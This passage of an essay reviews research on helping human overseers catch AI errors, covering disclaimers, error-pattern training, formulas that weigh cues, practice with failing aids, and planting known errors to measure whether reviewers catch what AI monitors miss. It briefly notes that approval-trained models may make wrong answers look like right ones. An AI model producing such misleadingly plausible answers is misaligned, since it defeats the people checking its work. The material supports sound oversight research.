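In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, some people worked alone, others saw an AI's answers, and the rest saw the answers plus a warning whenever an item belonged to a group the AI handled badly. Everyone judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in the other.

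The difficult hotel reviews had features anyone could see: one group had fewer than 50 words, and the other had more than three exclamation marks. A typical warning gave the model's accuracy for this type of item as 20%. Because each review was either real or fake, a participant who reversed the AI's answer on all ten difficult reviews would have got 7 right, compared with 3 for following it.

But the warnings made no detectable difference to accuracy on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Similarly, many people in the earlier experiments learned to ignore misleading cues but not to treat them as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

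Warnings did help with one pair of woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the warnings removed that disadvantage. The participants could tell the two species apart once they knew not to trust the AI. They had little skill of their own at spotting fake reviews, since people working alone were right only 56% of the time.

Cabrera and colleagues report that, on the review and bird tasks, people with the AI and the warnings did better overall than people working alone. The value of the warnings would show in a comparison with people who had the AI without warnings, and there overall performance was not detectably better on any of the three tasks. With about 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

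In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a program to group similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group, and people studied the descriptions as rules for when to use or ignore the AI. In the researchers' earlier work, participants had looked for such patterns themselves, and only half described them accurately.

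The researchers tested the rules on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Beside each case, some participants also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
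|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI and training in the rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, training and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI and recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Training improved accuracy by a statistically detectable 5.4 percentage points on the traffic lights but had no detectable effect on the exam questions. Adding recommendations to the training didn't increase the traffic-light gain.

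Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people needed less help with the exam questions because the AI was far better at them and gave explanations. In some explanations, the AI stated that the question couldn't be answered from the information given. Participants may therefore have already had a cue that gave them much of the information the rules would have provided.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the training failed on the exam questions. They proposed judging whether a failure pattern is worth teaching by two numbers:

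coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

A pattern counted as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least one in three answers fitting the pattern was wrong. Some patterns met this threshold, including two subjects in the health questions that together covered 36.7% of GPT-3.5's errors.

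The same two numbers, coverage and error ratio, can show whether a surface cue is worth teaching. In Sadi and colleagues' data, hedging has a coverage of about 25% and an error ratio of about 1.8 (128 wrong hedged answers to 72 right ones), well above the threshold. If the models hedged the same shares of their wrong and right answers but were wrong only 5% of the time, coverage would stay at 25%, but the error ratio would fall to about 0.12. Hedging would then fall below the threshold, although it could still help an overseer decide what to check first. Stringham and colleagues allow a lower threshold where mistakes are serious.

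More accurate models may have fewer error patterns that overseers can be taught. On a set of 4,900 school maths problems covering 49 skills, five skills were above the threshold for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one skill was above it for GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2% of errors. Overseers could easily learn that one pattern, but about nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors would fall outside it.

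Stringham and colleagues also found that the automatic descriptions were often poor. For GPT-3.5's maths exam errors, the descriptions from Mozannar and colleagues' method scored 2.4 out of 5 for how well they matched the known failure patterns. When GPT-4o was given all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, its descriptions scored about 4.5. People can't benefit much from studying inaccurate descriptions of the AI's failures.

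Finally, they argued that the combined accuracy of the person and AI was the wrong measure, because someone may know that the AI is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. They taught 20 people Mozannar and colleagues' original rules and asked them, before and after, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. Eighteen of them got better at predicting when the AI would fail. This measure suits an overseer who only has to choose what to check.

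The evidence is still weak, because everyone saw the same questions twice and there was no untaught comparison group. The participants were also doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after a trial with online workers went badly.

Some people also applied the rules where they didn't belong. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary maths but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think people matched the moral questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. Features such as length are easier to recognise than a kind of moral question, but an overseer could still misapply a rule about short factual answers to legal summaries.

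### Disclaimers and highlighting

People who read a disclaimer learn that an AI can be wrong, but not when. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested whether a disclaimer helps people follow good advice and reject bad advice. The 400 participants answered difficult questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

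Some participants saw plain advice. Others saw advice that ended with a reminder to "verify this information", advice with red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, or advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. On the law school questions, the advice was right half the time.

The researchers looked at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. They compared how often people followed the advice when it would have helped with how often they followed it when it wouldn't:

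appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. But the ratio can rise even if people become no better at telling them apart. Suppose they follow 80% of good advice and 60% of bad advice, for a ratio of 1.33. If a warning lowers both figures by 20 percentage points, the ratio rises to 1.5, although the gap is still 20 points. Both shares should therefore be examined separately.

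On the law school questions, the disclaimer led people to follow more of the good advice and less of the bad, and the ratio between the two improved by a statistically detectable amount. Highlighting and hints led people to follow less bad advice, but people also seemed to follow less good advice, though that drop could have been due to chance. On the jars, no intervention improved the ratio. The disclaimer made people move less towards the advice in general, and highlighting made them less willing to adopt good advice in full.

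The disclaimer's success is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every answer, so it couldn't show which ones were wrong. It could have helped only by making people read more carefully. The result comes from two law school questions, and the disclaimer had no similar effect on the jars, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a permanent disclaimer over time.

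Highlighting varies from one answer to the next, but it marks unlikely words, which may not be false. A correct word might be highlighted because a synonym was just as likely, while a wrong date can go unmarked because the model gave it a high probability. Clickable sources worked better in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, where they led people to agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Unlike disclaimers and highlighted words, sources give people evidence about the particular answer.

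More detailed warnings can lower trust without helping people decide when to rely on an AI. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards about the risks of using language models. Some of the 500 participants saw cards specific to health, and some also read why the risks arise. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by about 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific ones lowered it further. But on average, the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on it.

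Among people who knew more about AI, those who read the cards were more confident in these decisions than those who saw only the disclaimer. Knowing more may help people judge how a general risk applies to a particular use. The study didn't measure which answers people accepted, so it can't show whether their greater confidence was justified.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that people continued to trust advisory texts with disclaimers. Across 378 ratings, trust averaged 3.94 out of 5. That average combines all versions of the disclaimer, so it doesn't show how much any version affected trust.

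### Warnings about automation bias

A warning can also describe the overseer's own likely mistake. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested this with a simulated flight task and an automated aid in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the aid. It did not reduce errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid does not flag it.

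An overseer checking an AI's summary of a contract can make both kinds of error. Accepting a false statement is like an error of commission, and overlooking a clause that the summary leaves out is like an error of omission. Reading the summary more sceptically may help with the first, but noticing the missing clause requires going back to the contract.

A broader lesson in how to use AI can change behaviour, at least for a short time. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school students attended a brief workshop before using a language model on science problems. They accepted fewer prompts that left out necessary information and asked more follow-up questions than other students did. But they were not clearly better overall at distinguishing complete prompts from incomplete ones, so much of the change may have been greater caution.

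Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

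Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't say how overseers should achieve this awareness. A company might try to meet the requirement with a sentence on the screen, but the experiments give little reason to expect this to help overseers tell wrong answers from right ones. The duty to help people understand a system's limits could be more useful if companies took it to include giving overseers data on which answers tend to be wrong.

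### Training people to spot AI writing and lies

Researchers have directly taught people surface cues for telling AI writing from human writing, which is a different task from predicting AI error. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed people stories, news articles and recipes written by humans or by GPT-3. Without training, people were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. They often judged by spelling, grammar and style, and different people cited the same feature as evidence for opposite conclusions.

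The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new participants. The simplest was a set of instructions saying that repetition and factual mistakes could be helpful signs, while grammar, spelling and style could mislead. The second gave people three practice texts, with the right answer and an explanation after each. The third was similar but paired each practice text with one from the other source.

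Only the practice texts improved accuracy by a statistically detectable amount, and only to about 55%. Accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points for stories, 6 for recipes and 2 for news, but none of these gains was detectable on its own. Naming the cues was not enough, perhaps because people could easily skip the instructions. Even those who read them had to decide how much repetition was suspicious.

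In Milička and colleagues' study, people who got feedback but weren't told the cues did better, at 65.1%. But they saw the two texts side by side, which makes the task easier, and the study used a different model and language, so the higher score doesn't prove that feedback works better than instruction.

Long experience may also help. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites a study in which people who wrote with language models every day recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and pointed to specific features. But frequent users had no such advantage in Milička and colleagues' experiment. Writing with a model daily may teach people more about its style than asking it questions.

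Lie detection provides a larger body of evidence. Driskell's 2012 meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Deception Detection Training*, combined 16 studies and found that training improved accuracy moderately. Hauch and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 studies and found a somewhat smaller improvement. Training made people better at recognising lies but not at recognising true statements.

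Hauch and colleagues also found that training worked better when it covered what people said, such as how much relevant detail a story contained, than when it covered body language or tone of voice. This fits Hartwig and Bond's view that people would gain little from using the cues in a speaker's manner better. If the same is true of AI errors, teaching overseers to look for specific signs of error in the content would help more than teaching them about hedging or fluency.

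### Letting a formula weigh the cues

If the cues are known, a computer can use a formula to weigh them in the overseer's place. The formula's weights can be either those that best predict error in answers somebody has already checked or those that best reproduce an overseer's own judgments. The second method, called bootstrapping, doesn't require anyone to know which answers were wrong.

A copy of a person's judgment can be more accurate than the person because it always gives the same rating to answers with the same cues. In the lens model, this raises consistency (Rs) to 1, so the copy's achievement is G × Re.

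*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) compared judges with linear models of their own judgments on 52 tasks, including diagnosing illness, forecasting sales and predicting students' grades. It left out studies that gave people feedback, because professionals seldom receive it. On average, the models' achievement was 0.07 higher than the judges'. The gain was 0.12 for novices but 0.03 for experts, which is small enough to be due to chance.

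Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 tasks on which the model did better, but in their table, which rounds to two decimal places, it is ahead on 35, level on 6 and behind on 11. Its advantage was often very small. Correcting for problems such as unreliable measurement raised the average gain to 0.23 in the studies where this was possible.

The judges who most clearly beat their own models, by 0.14 to 0.19, were psychologists and students estimating people's IQs from responses to inkblots. They must have used something that a weighted sum of the listed cues couldn't represent, such as an informative combination of responses.

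The main objection to replacing an overseer with a formula is that a formula that counts hedges and words can't notice that a drug dose is impossible. An overseer can also read the whole answer, whereas most judges in the meta-analysis worked from written profiles and had little information beyond the listed cues, which gave the formulas an advantage.

The lens model equation shows how much a person must add to beat their own formula. The person wins if

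C > G × Re × (1 − Rs) / √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

where C is the correlation between the parts of the truth and of the person's judgment that the cues don't explain. The table compares the average laboratory task in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection with the made-up overseer from the first section, whose cues are much weaker.

| | Average laboratory task | Made-up overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching (G) | 0.81 | 0.9 |
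| Predictability (Re) | 0.79 | 0.3 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| C needed to beat one's own formula | 0.35 | 0.09 |

In the collection, C averaged 0.13 when people had to find the cues themselves. That is far too low for a person to beat the formula in the average laboratory task, but high enough for the made-up overseer, who would reach 0.29 against the formula's 0.27. A little knowledge of the subject can more than make up for a person's inconsistency when cues are as weak as most surface cues seem to be, though formulas easily beat people when cues are strong.

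Bootstrapping is also risky when people use a cue in the wrong direction. If long answers are wrong more often but an overseer trusts them more, the overseer has a negative G for length, and a formula that copied their judgments would make the same mistake more consistently. A formula fitted to checked answers would be safer for this cue, and nobody would need to persuade overseers to reverse a habit.

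Combining a person's judgment with a formula can work better than using either alone. Suppose the made-up overseer knows more about the subject, with a C of 0.2. This person achieves 0.33 alone, and the best formula for the cues achieves 0.30. If a computer applied the formula and added the person's judgment of the content with the right weight, the combination would achieve √(Re² + C²(1 − Re²)), or about 0.36.

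To get that benefit, overseers have to judge the content independently of the formula. If they saw the formula's score first, they might give less thought to the content or change their own judgment to match. In Mozannar and colleagues' experiment, people who saw recommendations without training did worse on the exam questions than people who saw only the AI's answers, though the difference could be due to chance. One alternative is to use the formula only to choose which 40 answers the overseer checks, without showing the scores.

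## Does practice on known AI errors help, and does it last?

Telling people that an AI makes mistakes seldom helps them find the mistakes, but practice might help more. A trainer could have overseers judge answers that someone has already checked, then reveal which were wrong. Long before language models existed, psychologists tried something similar by making automated aids fail during training.

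### Training with an aid that fails

In several of these experiments, engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could test a diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and other readings.

In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared trainees who saw a decision aid fail with trainees who only heard that it could. Those who had seen failures checked the aid's advice more, which is the main result and the one Trattner cites. People who later accepted wrong advice tended to be those who had checked least. But the experiment had only 24 participants, too few to show how well the training stops people from following wrong advice.

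*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gives a clearer answer, from a study of 88 participants. The researchers warned everyone to cross-check each diagnosis from an automated aid. The aid gave half the participants a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Then, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. Nine of the 44 people who had not seen the aid fail accepted this wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The difference is only just statistically significant.

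In the longer sessions, people's trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as their trust recovered. They looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to test each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for people who had not seen a failure.

But five of the 11 people who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five seem to have paid little attention to what the readings showed. An overseer can likewise open a cited page without noticing that it contradicts the answer.

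Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They wrote that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that simple practice can't overcome complacency. Reichenbach and colleagues' result is compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two people who had seen a failure still accepted the next one. But their result suggests that practice can reduce the problem if it includes failures.

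### People learn about the failures they meet

Practice on one kind of failure may not help with another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained half their participants with an aid that missed two of ten faults. After each training unit, an experimenter told them how many faults they had detected, so they knew about the misses. The other half heard that failures might occur but trained with an aid that caught all ten. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed a third.

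| | Saw the aid miss faults in training | Only heard that it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the next fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The training greatly reduced errors of omission (overlooked faults) but did not reduce errors of commission (following wrong advice). Trainees who had seen the aid miss faults looked at more readings than the others did while no alarm was sounding, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, the aid gave wrong diagnoses in training, and people then checked its diagnoses more closely but kept no closer watch when it was silent.

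The middle row of the table is easy to pass over, but it says a good deal about what training is for. A single missed fault during the test taught the untrained group nearly as much as the training had taught the others. The advantage of training was that the first miss happened where it did no harm. (The experiment had 23 usable participants, so each of these percentages rests on about ten people.)

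A later experiment trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated control system whose automatic repair function always worked, misdiagnosed faults or missed them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People made many more errors when the function misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one, and those who had trained with missed faults were especially likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned that the function was right whenever it did raise an alarm.

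False alarms are a third kind of failure. Researchers on warning systems distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no precautions when it is silent. Several studies suggest that false alarms and misses affect the two differently, but Bahner and colleagues say it is still disputed whether compliance and reliance are independent. None of these experiments trained people with false alarms, so they don't show whether people learn more from false alarms or from misses.

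A language model's answers can contain false statements or leave things out, and another AI that screens them first may flag sound ones. An overseer who practices only on false statements would probably get no better at noticing what is missing.

### Planting errors in the queue

Overseers can practise in separate sessions or during their real work. During real work, an organisation can slip answers it knows to be wrong into the queue and tell overseers about each one after they have dealt with it. Airport security has long used this method. Software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags, and screeners find out straight away whether they spotted them.

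Planting errors fixes two of the problems with learning from everyday work. The organisation knows the truth about every planted answer, so it can tell overseers about the ones they accepted without checking. Overseers also see errors more often. If 10 of the 200 answers in a queue are wrong, an overseer who checks 40 at random each day will find about 2 errors a day. One practice session with 40 answers, half of them wrong, shows the overseer 20 errors, as many as ten days of those checks.

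Planted errors can also measure how well overseers catch mistakes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws in their research and development work and record the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. AI monitors already do most of this reviewing, but people have to catch what the monitors miss, so the proposal is to watch the human score in particular. A falling score would suggest that staff were losing that ability.

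If an overseer catches about 70% of planted errors, an organisation needs to plant about 80 to estimate that person's catch rate to within 10 percentage points. At five a day, that takes 16 working days. The organisation must also remove every planted error the overseer misses before it reaches a customer.

### Do planted errors look like real ones?

People who build tests for AI reviewers of scientific papers have found that convincing errors are hard to make. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers listed 62 types of error found in psychology papers and planted 100 errors, ten per paper. Their early errors were so basic that the AI models found nearly all of them. To make better ones, the researchers also deleted text, so that a careful reader would have to notice that important information was missing.

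*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used four types of error (general, mathematical, numerical and citation) at three levels of severity. The researchers spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper, because a single copy with all 12 would look unlike a real paper. They also kept a clean copy to see how often reviewers objected to things that were fine. They warn that their mix of errors may not match the natural mix.

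Both tests were for AI reviewers, but the difficulty is worse for anyone teaching people surface cues. If a trainer changes one date in a correct answer, the answer becomes wrong but keeps the length, hedges and citations of a correct one. Practice on such answers would teach overseers that surface cues don't predict error, even if they do predict the model's own errors.

Mixing edited errors with natural ones would weaken the link between hedging and error but not remove it. Suppose models hedged as they did in Sadi and colleagues' data, and half the practice answers were wrong. If all the errors were natural, someone who kept careful records would need about 240 answers to have a good chance of detecting that hedging is a sign of error. If half of the wrong answers were made by editing right answers, fewer of the wrong ones would contain hedges, and the same person would need about 830.

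Wrong answers that the model actually gave are therefore much better than edited errors for learning surface cues. But if the trainer takes them from the errors that overseers caught last year, the set will over-represent errors that are easy to catch, and any cue that overseers already use will look more valid than it is. Errors found by checking a random sample of answers don't have this problem. Edited errors are still fine for practising the check itself, since the overseer has to compare the changed date with the source in any case.

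### Does practice make people too suspicious?

A practice set in which half the answers are wrong might leave overseers expecting too many errors. People adjust to how often they find things, as Wolfe and colleagues' participants did when they searched for rare targets.

Excessive suspicion can lead an overseer to reject many right answers. Suppose an overseer can tell wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of about 0.76, and their suspicion follows bell curves of the same width for both. When half the answers are wrong, they will be right most often if they reject every answer whose suspicion level is above the midpoint between the two curves. They would then reject 69% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones. With the same threshold in the queue of 200 answers with 10 errors, they would reject about 7 of the 10 wrong answers and 59 of the 190 right ones.

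That would be a serious problem for someone who must accept or reject answers on sight, but not for someone who only has to choose which answers to check. If the same overseer checked the 40 answers that seemed most suspicious, those 40 would include about 5 of the 10 errors regardless of how suspicious the overseer was in general, because the selection depends only on how the answers rank against each other.

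There is little evidence on how long suspicion lasts, but it is fairly reassuring. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, people who had seen an early failure checked more but did not take detectably longer to deal with the aid's diagnoses. They had seen only one failure, so the result may not apply to a session in which half the diagnoses are wrong. Among the 45 people who trained with different kinds of failure, the resulting differences in trust disappeared during the test a week later.

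A trainer can guard against the problem by telling overseers the real error rate and by making errors rarer from one practice session to the next. Scoring overseers separately on sound and bad claims also helps. In one of Trattner's simulations, people who became more cautious without learning anything rejected or doubted about 4 percentage points more of the bad claims, but accepted about 10 points fewer of the sound ones. On a test with few sound claims, this would have looked like progress.

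### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An overseer who reads the AI's answer first may never form their own judgment to compare with the outcome. Designers have therefore tried cognitive forcing functions, which are interventions meant to make people think first. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes these interventions, which push people to weigh the evidence for themselves, from explanations and displays of confidence, which are supposed to help people understand how reliable the AI is. Lessons about surface cues have the same aim as explanations, so they belong in that category.

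Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that overreliance fell when people had to judge before they saw the AI's answer. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), people often found that study's most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome. Judging first also takes time, and an overseer who had to work out 200 answers before reading the AI's would have little need for the AI.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a less demanding way to make people think before they accept AI output. Many AI tools now write a plan before they carry out a task, and users can accept the plan without checking it, just as they can with any other output. In the experiment, 214 people did writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews, with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to answer short questions about the plan's assumptions, a second had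 to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. In separate interviews with 12 people, though, users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so an organisation that chose its training by overseers' preferences would have chosen the less effective exercise.

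Reducing people's overreliance on an AI during a task does not necessarily teach them to do better on later ones. Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) that show this. Participants judged the nutrients in meals. They learned when an AI explained the relevant facts without recommending an answer, and when they gave their own answer and then read a correct explanation. But when they decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation with its explanation, they learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right.

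So judging first is not enough if people then see a conclusion they can adopt. When overseers practice on AI errors, they should therefore judge the answer and then read an explanation of what was wrong with it, written by someone other than the AI being judged. The content of the explanation also matters. Trattner cites a 2025 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which explanations that contrasted the right answer with a likely misconception improved the decisions people later made without the AI.

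### What remains after a month

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In each of three phases, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated. They then discussed each one with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. The chatbot, built on GPT-4o with web search, had instructions to argue people out of wrong judgments and to reinforce right ones. Finally, participants judged new items with no help.

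Accuracy rose by 21% on average when people had the chatbot's help. Their unassisted accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3% between the start of the study and week 4, mostly because they got worse at recognising fakes.

The evidence for the decline is mixed. Rani and colleagues found no significant change in the unaided judgments participants made at the start of each phase, before talking to the chatbot. The study also had no comparison group that judged the same items for a month without a chatbot, so tiredness or boredom could account for some of the fall. It is clearer that a month of conversations with a well-informed AI produced no detectable improvement in people's own judgment, even though each conversation explained why an item was real or fake.

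Lessons in how to weigh evidence have had longer-lasting effects. Trattner notes that the effects of most attempts to protect people against false claims wear off within weeks or months, where researchers have measured this. The exceptions were school lessons and a podcast that taught rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, which still helped a year later. Training with failing aids has been tested only over short periods. Reichenbach and colleagues' participants worked for about two hours at most, and the 45 trainees came back after a week.

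### Verification Learning Theory

Trattner proposed Verification Learning Theory in October 2026 to explain why people can learn so little from accurate help. The theory is about people who judge whether evidence supports a claim. An AI gives them its own verdict, and afterwards they get a correct explanation from another source. In one of Trattner's examples, the claim is that a sports drink improves the performance of people who don't exercise regularly, and the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The rule people should learn from this example is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied.

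The theory starts from the model of checking described earlier, in which people examine the evidence less often the more reliable the AI seems, unless the task requires them to. It adds that people strengthen their grasp of the rule each time they examine the evidence, and much less when they read the explanation without having examined the evidence first. It also predicts that this grasp fades, and that months later people will judge a new claim well only if it is still strong enough for the rule to come to mind.

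For these two steps, Trattner borrows an equation from research on memory:

strength of a rule = ln(s + w₁t₁^(−d₁) + w₂t₂^(−d₂) + …)

where s reflects what the person knew before practice and each further term stands for one practice claim. The time since that claim is t, and d sets how fast its effect decays. The weight w is 1 if the person checked the evidence and a small fraction if they only read the explanation. Practice decays faster when it comes while the rule is already fresh in mind, so spreading it out works better than cramming.

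People may learn less from an AI that is always right than from one that sometimes errs, even when a correct explanation follows every verdict. Trattner simulated practice on 24 claims, eight for each of three rules, in three weekly sessions, with a test 90 days later. The table gives typical results over 1,000 settings of the simulation's unknown quantities.

| Practice with an AI that | Claims people checked | Later accuracy, compared with the top row |
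|---|---|---|
| Is always right, and people know it | 16% | – |
| Is always right, but people hear that it errs | 40% | +2.4 points |
| Errs, and people hear that it does | 57% | +3.6 points |
| Is always right, but the task requires a check | 100% | +5.8 points |

In the last row's task, people choose which of several changes to the evidence would alter the verdict, rather than judging whether the claim holds up. For the sports drink, the answer is a trial in people who don't exercise regularly. People can't copy that answer from the AI's verdict, so anyone who seriously tries to answer has to look at the evidence.

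These figures follow from the theory's assumptions, so they aren't evidence that people learn this way. They also vary a lot with the settings. The gain in the last row ranged from 1.3 to 13.9 points in the middle 80% of simulations, and it would disappear if people learned as much from reading explanations as from checking.

Trattner proposes an experiment that could disprove the theory. Every participant would see the same correct verdicts and explanations, but half would hear that the AI sometimes errs and half that it never does. Within each half, some would only judge whether the claim holds up, and the others would identify which change to the evidence matters. The theory predicts that doubt about the AI will improve people's judgment months later in the simple task but make no difference in the demanding one, where everybody checks anyway.

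A rival explanation is that doubt makes people check more thoroughly, not just more often, in which case it should help a little even in the demanding task. In the simulations, doubling what people learn under doubt produced a difference of only 0.9 points in that task. Even showing that the true difference is smaller than 2 points would take about 530 people per group. The experiment could refute the theory, but it could not easily distinguish the theory from a mild version of its rival.

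The theory doesn't cover everyday oversight, as Trattner acknowledges, because overseers rarely get a correct explanation after each answer. Practice on known errors could provide one. A trainer could also borrow the demanding task by asking overseers which sentence of a source would need to change for the AI's summary to be right, which they can't answer from a general feeling that the summary looks fine.

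### Checking or cues?

Overseers have limited training time, which they could spend learning which answers to check or how to check them. The number of errors an overseer catches is the number of errors in the answers they check, multiplied by the share of those errors they notice. The table applies this to the queue of 200 answers with 10 errors and time for 40 checks. It assumes that wrong answers tend to be longer, as in *The Illusion of Progress*, and uses made-up figures for the share of errors the overseer notices.

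| Overseer | Errors met | Share noticed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks at random, not very well | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Checks the longest answers, not very well | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Checks at random, carefully | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Checks the longest answers, carefully | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |

With these figures, the two kinds of training help about equally, and each helps more when the person has also had the other. Which should come first depends on the cue and the person. If hedging were the only cue, learning it would raise the number of errors met from 2 to about 3, so learning to check would help more. Learning to check would also help more for people who notice few errors to begin with. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' participants had a lot of room to improve, since those who opened a source when the AI was wrong usually still got the answer wrong. The trained students in Reichenbach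 and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rejected the wrong diagnosis about 80% of the time even without seeing an earlier failure.

The table leaves out the extra time that careful checking takes. If that limited overseers to 25 answers a day, one who chose answers at random would catch about 1.1 errors, hardly more than before. One who knew that long answers were riskier would lose fewer catches, because they would skip the answers least likely to be wrong.

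## Does what overseers learn carry over to a new model?

An overseer who has learned that a model's long answers are risky has learned this about one model on one kind of task. AI companies release new models every few months, and even successive versions can behave differently. In Onweller and colleagues' audit, for example, the pages Claude Opus 4.6 cited supported its claims much less often than its predecessor's did.

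A cue can stop working because a new model makes different mistakes, though some changes in the mistakes models make will help overseers. But developers also train models to give answers that people approve of, which may make wrong answers look more like right ones. That would tend to make surface cues less useful over time.

### Better models, worse teams

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its advice on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes errors on elderly patients, so the doctor, who still trusts it on those patients, will accept some wrong advice.

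The researchers tested this by having online workers decide whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. The researchers set the true answers at random, so workers could learn when Marvin tended to be wrong, for example on blue squares, but not how to spot defects themselves.

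Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now fail on just the small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These workers did better than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right, and they did worse than they would have without the update.

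The payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose a worker has learned the old pattern perfectly and keeps following it after the update, accepting Marvin's advice on the same 80% of objects.

| What happens to Marvin | Marvin's accuracy | Worker's average earnings per object |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 80% | 3.2 cents |
| The update only removes errors | 85% | 3.2 cents |
| All the errors move to objects the worker trusts | 85% | 0.2 cents |

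Someone who knew nothing about Marvin and accepted all its advice after the update would earn 1 cent per object, which is more than someone relying on outdated knowledge would earn in the worst case.

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues define a similar score for AI:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

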